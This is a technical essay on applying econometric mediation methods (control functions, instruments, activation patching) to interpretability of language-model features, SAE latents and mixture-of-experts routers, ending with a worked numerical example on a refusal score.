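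In the Roy model, people take up the mediator when it benefits them. Hogan-Hennessy concedes that this won't hold in every setting, and it may not hold in networks for two reasons. Training lowers a loss averaged over many inputs, so it can produce a feature that helps on most of them and hurts on some. The loss also measures something other than the analyst's outcome. For example, training to predict text doesn't directly reward a high refusal score.

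The connection is even weaker for latents. They compete to reconstruct the activations, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes, rather than to improve the model's output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared what activates latents with how latents affect the model's output. They sampled 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma-2 models and listed the 20 tokens that each latent's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent after the phrase "In my experience," promotes those 20 tokens.

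Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, while those in the last third had the reverse. Few latents scored highly on both. For instance, a latent in layer 8 that responds to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. A low output score doesn't prove that a latent is useless, since it may affect the output through later latents, and the test covers only the latent's own tokens after one phrase.

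The scores are still useful in practice. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised a measure of steering quality from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the larger model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The paper's main result, a two- to threefold improvement, compares the filtered latents with the lower scores from an earlier benchmark. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing latents only by their correlation with a behaviour is a poor way to find those that change it.

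### Information that the model holds but may not use

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked Gemma-2-9B's latents by how closely they align with the direction of a truthfulness probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

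They then removed latents from the activations while the model answered under an instruction to deceive. Removing latents on both lists changed 13–27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing latents that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%. When they ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only latents narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. We should also expect some gap because they had chosen the shared latents partly for their influence on the answer.

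*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies small transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order, a task whose relevant variables are known. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing that information from the activations had almost no effect. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random connection. Further tests suggested that the attention mechanism uses depth to find the matching bracket, so the removal result isn't enough to conclude that the model doesn't use depth.

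Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a direction affects behaviour. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, even though the lower score was clearly better than chance. Removing a direction that scored 0.778 reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points. These results cover only one direction from each of three models, so they don't establish a cut-off score.

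The mismatch also occurs with good probes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for steering in all six of its main comparisons and in 59 of 60 further combinations across layers. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studied image models that count objects, found that patching some middle-layer activations changed the count even though probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

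These studies make selection on benefits less plausible, but they don't test it. They compare features or directions with one another, while selection on benefits is a claim about a single feature across inputs.

### Routers compared with the best available route

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, came closer to a direct test. They took correct solutions to hard maths problems and, at each token, compared the router's choice of experts with 32 alternatives. Each alternative used the same number of experts, drawn with random noise from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts. They judged each set of experts by the probability it gave to the actual next token.

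The results below are for the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The columns group tokens by their average probability under the alternatives.

| | Above 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's route was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability under the router's route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability under the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

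On the hardest tokens, the router picked the best route less often than the roughly 3% expected by chance. Its choices were usually middling, though they were in the top ten 36.7% of the time, compared with 30.3% by chance.

The gap of 20.4 percentage points overstates what a better router could gain, because it comes from picking the best of 33 routes after seeing the next token. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that some of those tokens may have been lucky samples. The average alternative is a fairer comparison, and the router's route gave about the same probability as that average. This is good evidence that selection on benefits is weak on hard tokens. The other three models they tested showed the same general pattern.

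This is because, during training, the model runs only the experts that the router selects, so the prediction loss contains no information about what the others would have done. The gradient of the prediction loss with respect to an unselected expert's score is exactly zero. Load balancing can make the router select different experts, but it depends on overall usage, not on which expert would have helped with a particular token.

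Retraining only the final router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters, slightly improved results on competition maths in both models tested. So at least part of the problem was the routing rather than the experts. *C3PO* (2025) also reports a substantial gap between default and best routes on six benchmarks.

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves that routing each input to a single expert can match the best expert in every region of the input space, apart from the statistical error from learning the router and experts. The result requires that straight boundaries can separate the regions and that each region has a strong specialist.

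### What follows if selection on benefits fails

A feature that doesn't activate where it helps most can still cause selection bias. For example, the danger latent may add the same amount to every refusal score but activate mainly on requests that the model would refuse anyway. In the control function, ρ₀ and ρ₁ would then be equal but not zero. The regression would still need its control terms, but the adjustment for compliers, (ρ₁ − ρ₀)Γ, would be zero. If activation is unrelated to the score both with and without the latent, both coefficients are zero and there is no selection bias.

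An analyst who can rerun a sample of inputs can tell which case applies by running each one with the latent off and on, then plotting both scores against a. Parallel sloping lines mean there is selection, but not selection on benefits, and flat lines mean there is no selection. If the lines curve, a single ρ₀ or ρ₁ may not describe them. The lines should come from inputs with the same treatment, because the prompt can change both a and the score.

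### Reading the latent cost

Econometricians need a control function because they can't observe a person's reluctance. In a network, the analyst can read the corresponding quantity, *a*, but this alone doesn't help much. With a fixed threshold, the feature is either on for all inputs with the same *a* or off for all of them, so the analyst can only compare inputs just above and just below the threshold, as in a regression discontinuity design.

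Randomising the threshold solves this. Suppose the experimenter draws θ independently for each input from a distribution F, and the unit's value jumps at the threshold, so that θ affects the output only through D. Among inputs with the same a, chance alone then decides which are on:

Pr(D = 1 | a) = F(a).

It follows that

E[Y | D = 1, Z = z, a] − E[Y | D = 0, Z = z, a] = E[Y(z, 1) − Y(z, 0) | Z = z, a].

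This is an argument from the threshold rule, not a published result. It needs no assumption about the shape of the control function, and it gives the marginal effect of the mediator at every a where 0 < F(a) < 1.

For example, suppose half of the inputs have a = 0.8 and a score of 1 with the unit off, while the other half have a = 1.6 and a score of 5 with the unit off. Turning the unit on adds 1 to the score in both groups. If θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the unit is on for 40% of the first group and 80% of the second. Across all inputs, the mean score is 4.67 with the unit on and 2.00 with it off, a difference of 2.67. Comparing only inputs with the same a gives the correct effect, 1, in each group.

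An experimenter who can randomise θ can usually patch the unit as well, which gives the same information with less noise. Randomising θ is more useful when someone else ran the model and logged a, θ and the output. An analyst can also use it to benchmark the control function, by estimating the effect without a and comparing the result with the estimate that uses a. For an expert in a mixture-of-experts model, a is its routing score minus the lowest score that would have put it in the selected set, so the analyst also needs the other experts' scores.

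### Features that share the work

The control function treats one feature as the mediator and counts everything else as part of the direct effect. But features often affect one another, which makes it hard to say how much of an effect is due to each.

In the earlier example, a feature for violent language, A, activates the danger latent, B, and also raises refusal separately. To find how much of A's effect passes through B, we need the refusal score when B responds as if A were on while the rest of the network responds as if A were off:

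Y(A = 0, B = B(A = 1)).

A has to be on along one path and off along another. Causal inference researchers call such a variable a recanting witness. No experiment that gives each person a single value of A can produce this combination. Separate instruments for A and B wouldn't produce it either, without further assumptions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that every component in a transformer has this problem, because the residual stream always carries earlier information around the component.

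Patching can produce the combination by copying B's value from a run with A on into a run with A off. B's contribution can still differ when A is on, because A and B can interact.

The weapon changes A, so the relationship between reluctance and outcomes may also differ between the two versions of a request. Hogan-Hennessy's equations don't allow that difference.

Features can also compensate for one another, so a researcher who removes them one at a time may miss them all. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a partial version of this in GPT-2 small. Corrupting one attention head, L10H2, lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the ordinary model, but by 0.31 when the name mover heads were also corrupted. Testing every combination isn't practical, because the 26 heads in that circuit have about 67 million subsets of two or more.

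*Stories in Space* (2026) may be another example. Steering a language model at one layer had the intended effect there, but the effect faded within a few layers and didn't change the model's behaviour. Steering at a range of layers did change it. The paper attributes the fading to self-repair, in which later layers undo the change. However, later layers may instead add other information that outweighs the change, and the fading alone doesn't show which happened.

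Chains of features are a separate difficulty because one feature can change a second, and the second can change the output, without the first having any overall effect on the output. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

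This can hide how a model builds a feature. In Pythia-70M, researchers had found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their method did not show what activates it. Mueller searched for causes of the feature's activity instead of causes of the output, and found a chain of earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists.

### Extrapolating from the threshold to the prompt

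A small random shift in the threshold affects only inputs whose value of a is close to θ, but the prompt may raise a far above θ on its compliers. The analyst therefore has to extrapolate from the effect on the first group to the effect on the second.

Suppose θ is 1 and the experimenter varies it between 0.9 and 1.1. The latent adds about 2 to the refusal score on the requests that this affects. Mentioning a weapon raises a to 3 on every complier. All of these curves give an effect of 2 at the threshold:

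| Effect of the latent at pre-activation a | Effect on the prompt's compliers |
|---|---|
| 2 at every a | 2 |
| 2a | 6 |
| 2a up to a = 2, then constant at 4 | 4 |

Precise data might rule out the constant effect, but the other two curves are identical between 0.9 and 1.1. No amount of data from that range can distinguish them, so the answer depends on which curve the analyst assumes.

The analyst can instead vary the threshold widely. If θ sometimes rises above 3, the latent is sometimes off on the compliers, and the analyst can measure its effect on them directly. This works for the natural indirect effect but generally not for the pure indirect effect, which requires giving the latent its weapon value in a prompt without the weapon. Lowering the threshold in that prompt turns the latent on at a(0), a weaker value that the network may never produce by itself.

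The econometrics paper *Estimating Causal Effects of Discrete and Continuous Treatments with Binary Instruments* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to extrapolate, which estimates effects for the whole population using an instrument with only two values. The method measures the local correlation between a person's rank in take-up and their potential outcome, and allows this correlation to differ at each level of the outcome. Its key assumption is that the correlation is the same at both values of the instrument.

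Unlike Hogan-Hennessy's model, theirs lets a person's rank change with the instrument. That could be useful if the instrument reorders which inputs are closest to activating a feature. But their model doesn't cover mediation, so it would have to be extended to separate direct from indirect effects. In a network, researchers could test the assumption on a sample of inputs by measuring both potential outcomes.

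Experts raise a further problem, because the router determines which tokens each one learns from. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) concludes that whether an accurate model can be used to learn what each expert computes depends on which data the router sends to each expert. A wide random bias would send an expert tokens unlike any it processed in training, so the measured effect would be real but would describe the expert's behavior outside the role it learned.

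### Costs that apply during training

So far, the weights have stayed fixed while the penalty for activation changed. Changing a penalty that applies only during training, such as the one a sparse autoencoder places on active latents, can change the features themselves.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a simple case. Suppose a group of related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, share a general direction for fruit, and k of them are present at once. An autoencoder can use a separate latent for each concept or one latent for fruit. With a penalty of κ per active latent, the single latent becomes cheaper when κ exceeds

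α² × k / (k − 1),

where α measures how much each concept differs from the general direction. A simple comparison gives the same formula. Separate latents cost κk, while a single latent costs κ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. In synthetic data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings they tested.

If k is 3 and α is 0.5, the boundary is 0.375. In this model, raising the penalty from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore replaces the apple latent with one for fruit, rather than making the apple latent activate less often. D(0) and D(1) would then refer to different features, so the comparison would no longer have a single mediator.

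Real dictionaries can change in less tidy ways. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, even though the model may rely on the general category.

A researcher can still study a training penalty by treating each training run as the unit of analysis. They would randomly assign the penalty across many runs and compare how the trained networks behave. For autoencoders, they would insert each one's reconstruction into the network and compare the network's outputs. This gives the penalty's total effect, but doesn't show how much of it passes through any one latent.

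The tests below assume that the analyst can rerun the model on at least a sample of inputs.

| Assumption | Test | What failure looks like | Does patching avoid the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Run both prompts and count the four combinations of D(0) and D(1) | The treatment turns the feature off on some inputs | Yes, each defier's own effect enters the average |
| Selection on benefits | Plot the output with the feature off and on against a, for one treatment at a time | The feature's effect doesn't rise with a | Yes, patching needs no model of why the feature activates |
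| Unobserved latent cost | Estimate the effect without a, then compare it with the answer from a randomised threshold | The two answers differ by more than sampling error | Yes, each input is its own comparison |
| Separate mediators | Patch features one at a time and then together | The joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects | Only partly, since a feature's effect still depends on the others |
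| Extrapolation | Compare the values of a on inputs that the instrument moves and inputs that the prompt moves | The ranges barely overlap, and the answer changes with the assumed curve | Yes, the experimenter can patch the prompt's compliers directly |
| Same network at every cost | Match features between training runs by their directions and the inputs that activate them | A feature has no clear match, or its match activates on different inputs | No, patching measures effects within one trained network |

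## A worked example with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, so we know the true effects and can check each method's answer against them. As before, Z = 1 when we add a mention of a weapon to a request, D = 1 when a danger feature is active, and Y is the refusal score.

Each request has a resistance R, spread evenly between 0 and 1. R is the rank from the control function, and the feature activates when R is at most p. The value of p depends on the request and on the feature's cost of activation:

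| | Normal cost | Low cost |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon (Z = 0) | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 |
| Weapon (Z = 1) | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |

The scores are

Y(z, 0) = z + 2R and Y(z, 1) = z + 2.

Turning the feature on therefore adds 2 − 2R to the score, which is 2 for the least resistant requests and 0 for the most resistant. With the feature off, the model refuses resistant requests more firmly, perhaps because other features respond to the dangers this one misses. Mentioning a weapon adds 1 whether the feature is on or off.

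We randomly assign which version of a request the model receives and which cost applies, with equal numbers in each of the four combinations. For now, we assume the cost affects the score only through the feature. We want to estimate the effects at normal cost.

### Patching each request

At normal cost, the weapon raises p from 0.2 to 0.6, which divides the requests into three groups.

| Group | Range of R | Share | Average score, no weapon, feature off | Average effect of the feature |
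|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Compliers | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Never active | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The true indirect effect is the share of compliers times the effect on them, 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48. The direct effect is 1.00, so the total effect is 1.48.

An experimenter who can patch the feature doesn't need to know R or any of these formulas. Four runs of each request are enough:

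| Run | A request with R = 0.3 | Average over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon, no patch | 0.6 | 1.36 |
| No weapon, feature set to its state with the weapon | 2.0 | 1.84 |
| Weapon, feature set to its state without the weapon | 1.6 | 2.36 |
| Weapon, no patch | 3.0 | 2.84 |

For example, the first average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.36, since always-active requests score 2 even without a weapon. Denoising gives an indirect effect of 1.84 − 1.36 = 0.48, and noising gives the same result, 2.84 − 2.36 = 0.48, because the weapon doesn't change the feature's effect. The direct effect is 2.36 − 1.36 = 1.00.

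With 1,000 randomly sampled requests, the standard error of the indirect effect would be about 0.02.

### Setting the feature at random

If the experimenter instead sets the feature on or off at random across all requests, the difference in average scores is the average of 2 − 2R, which is 1.0. The weapon raises the share of requests in which the feature is active by 0.4, so the indirect effect is 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40.

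The experiment has no selection bias, but it measures the effect on all requests, which is 1.0, and the effect on compliers is 1.2. The missing 0.08 is the covariance between a request's response to the weapon and the feature's effect on that request.

The interventional indirect effect, calculated by giving each request a random draw from the feature's overall distribution, is also 0.40. *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects* (Yu, Ge and Elwert, 2024) examines the gap between natural effects and their interventional substitutes. In this example, averaging the feature's effect over the compliers alone would close the gap.

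### Regression on natural activations

Now suppose an analyst has only logs from normal cost, which record Z, D and Y but not R.

| | Average score, feature on | Average score, feature off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Weapon | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

For instance, the inactive requests without a weapon have R between 0.2 and 1. Their average R is 0.6, so their average score is 1.2.

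Multiplying the average gap of 0.6 by the 0.4 rise in activation gives an estimated indirect effect of 0.24, half the true value. To estimate the direct effect, the analyst compares requests with the same feature state. The weapon raises the score by 1.0 among requests where the feature is active and by 1.4 among those where it is inactive. The feature is active in 40% of all requests, so the estimated direct effect is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.4 = 1.24.

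Hogan-Hennessy's bias terms account for the error:

| | True effect on compliers | Selection bias | Group differences | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon | 1.2 | −1.0 | +0.6 | 0.8 |
| Weapon | 1.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 | 0.4 |

The selection bias is negative because requests that activate the feature would have had lower scores without it than other requests. The feature also has a larger effect on the requests that activate it than on compliers, which partly offsets this bias. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.24 more precise but no closer to 0.48.

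### The cost instrument alone

If the logs also include requests at low cost, the analyst can use cost as an instrument. Lowering the cost has the following effects:

| | Rise in average score | Rise in share active | Effect per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon | 1.64 − 1.36 = 0.28 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Weapon | 2.96 − 2.84 = 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both answers are correct for the requests where the lower cost activates the feature. Those requests have R between 0.2 and 0.4 without a weapon, and between 0.6 and 0.8 with one. The weapon's compliers have R between 0.2 and 0.6, so neither answer equals their average effect of 1.2. Multiplying each answer by the 0.4 share of compliers would give indirect effects of 0.56 and 0.24.

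The problem is that changing the cost while the weapon stays the same never activates the feature on requests with R between 0.4 and 0.6, which make up half of the compliers. Comparing requests without a weapon at low cost (p = 0.4) to requests with a weapon at normal cost (p = 0.6) captures this activation, but it also includes the weapon's direct effect. The average score rises by 2.84 − 1.64 = 1.20 between these two groups, and the instrument alone can't divide this into a direct effect of 1.00 and an effect of 0.20 through the feature.

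### The control function

The control function fills this gap by assuming a shape for the relationship between scores and resistance. The simplest assumption is a straight line, which is correct in this example. *Beyond LATE with a Discrete Instrument* (Brinch, Mogstad and Wiswall, 2017) shows that with a restriction of this general kind, an instrument with only a few values can recover the marginal effect.

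The analyst needs the average score for each combination of weapon, cost and feature state. The value of p determines the average R in each group, because R is between 0 and p for active requests and between p and 1 for inactive ones.

| Weapon | Cost | p | Average R, active | Score, active | Average R, inactive | Score, inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Normal | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
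| No | Low | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Yes | Normal | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Yes | Low | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The calculation then has four steps:

1. **Feature off, no weapon.** As average R rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the score rises from 1.2 to 1.4. The slope is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 and the intercept is 1.2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0, so the line is 2R.
2. **Feature on, no weapon.** The score is 2.0 at both values of average R, so the line is flat at 2. Subtracting the first line gives the feature's effect, 2 − 2R.
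3. **With a weapon.** The same method gives 1 + 2R with the feature off and 3 with it on. The effect of the feature is again 2 − 2R, and the weapon raises both lines by 1.00, which is the direct effect.
4. **Compliers.** The average of 2 − 2R between R = 0.2 and R = 0.6 is 1.2. Multiplying by the 0.4 share of compliers gives the indirect effect, 0.48.

The general formula gives the same answer. Its coefficients are β = 1, δ = 0, ρ₀ = 2 and ρ₁ = 0. The compliers' average resistance is 0.4, which is 0.1 below the overall average, so Γ = −0.1 and

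indirect effect = 0.4 × [1 + (0 − 2) × (−0.1)] = 0.48.

This is the effect at normal cost. At low cost, the compliers are the requests between 0.4 and 0.8, and the indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Hogan-Hennessy's formula averages over everyone in the data, so applying it to all the logs would give 0.40. This matches the result from random setting only by coincidence.

The answer also depends on the assumed shape. Suppose the analyst uses the standard version, which assumes that the latent cost is normally distributed and that scores change linearly with it. The probit fits all four values of p exactly, so the first stage doesn't reveal a problem. But at normal cost, the second stage gives an indirect effect of 0.46 and a direct effect of 1.01. The fitted averages differ from the true ones by at most about 0.03, so the analyst would need a lot of data to detect the difference.

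The error is small because the two costs provide information on both sides of the requests between 0.4 and 0.6.

### A small leak

Now suppose that low cost also adds 0.1 to every score, whether or not the feature is active. This could happen in a network if the change in cost also affected the output through a path outside the feature. The feature still adds 2 − 2R, and scores at normal cost don't change, so the true effects are still 0.48 and 1.00.

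The condition on the instrument in Hogan-Hennessy's 2025 paper allows this leak. Hogan-Hennessy's June 2026 slides rule it out with a stricter condition, that the instrument affects the outcome only through the mediator.

Repeating the calculation gives these lines:

| | No weapon | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Feature off | −0.6 + 3R | 0.2 + 3R |
| Feature on | 1.9 + R | 2.7 + R |
| Apparent effect of the feature | 2.5 − 2R | 2.5 − 2R |

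For example, the inactive requests without a weapon now score 1.2 at normal cost and 1.5 at low cost. Their average R differs by only 0.1 between the two costs, so the slope becomes 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 and the intercept becomes 1.2 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.6.

The apparent effect on compliers is 2.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.7, which gives an indirect effect of 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.68. The estimated direct effect, the amount by which the weapon raises both lines, is now only 0.80. The two estimates still add up to the correct total of 1.48, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the error.

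### Why the leak grows

The leak adds 0.1 to every score, but lowering the cost activates only a fifth of the requests. The analyst assumes that the whole rise in the average score comes from that fifth, which overstates the effect per activation by 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. Applying this error to the 0.4 share of compliers overstates the indirect effect by 0.20. In this linear example,

error in the indirect effect = leak × share of compliers / shift in p.

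The direct effect is too low by the same amount. A smaller shift in p makes both errors larger, even if the leak stays at 0.1:

| Shift in p from lowering the cost | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2.48 | −1.00 |

A high F statistic doesn't rule out this problem, because F also rises with sample size. With 100,000 requests at each cost, a shift in p from 0.20 to 0.22 gives an F statistic of about 120, far above the usual cut-off of 10.

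A leak can also make the correction worse than no correction. With the original shift of 0.2, a leak of 0.12 makes the corrected estimate overstate the indirect effect by 0.24, while ordinary regression understates it by the same amount.

The leaky model fits all eight average scores exactly, so they provide no evidence of the leak. Individual scores can. Kline and Walters mention a check for yes/no outcomes, where an invalid instrument can imply an average outside the range from 0 to 1 for the people it moves. A similar check works here. Among requests without a weapon, the implied average score with the feature on, for those that low cost activates, is

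(0.4 × 2.1 − 0.2 × 2.0) / 0.2 = 2.2.

But no active request without a weapon scores above 2.1, so an average of 2.2 is impossible. In real logs, scores would vary much more, which could easily hide a leak of this size.

The test is simpler when the experimenter has access to the network. The experimenter runs the same request at both costs and looks at cases where the feature's state stays the same. Any change in the score must then come through a route other than the feature. For example, a request without a weapon and with R = 0.9 leaves the feature off at both costs, but its score rises from 1.8 to 1.9.

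### Which method to use

| Method | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Source of any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-request patching | 0.48 | 1.00 | None |
| Random setting, averaged over all requests | 0.40 | 1.00 | Uses the average effect instead of the compliers' effect |
| Regression on natural activations | 0.24 | 1.24 | Selection bias and group differences |
| Cost instrument alone | 0.56 or 0.24 | Not estimated | Measures the effect on the requests that the cost moves |
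| Control function, correct shape | 0.48 | 1.00 | None |
| Control function, normal shape | 0.46 | 1.01 | Wrong assumed shape |
| Control function with a leak of 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | Cost affects the score by another route |

Same-request patching is the better choice for a reader with access to the network's internals. The control function matches it only when the instrument has no leak and the assumed shape is correct, while patching needs neither condition. Patching does require the patched state to be realistic, which it is by construction in this example.

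An analyst who must rely on the control function should report the shift in p with the estimate and calculate how large a leak would overturn the conclusion. For example, if the shift is 0.2 and the share of compliers is 0.4, a leak of 0.24 would produce an apparent indirect effect of 0.48 even if the true effect were zero.
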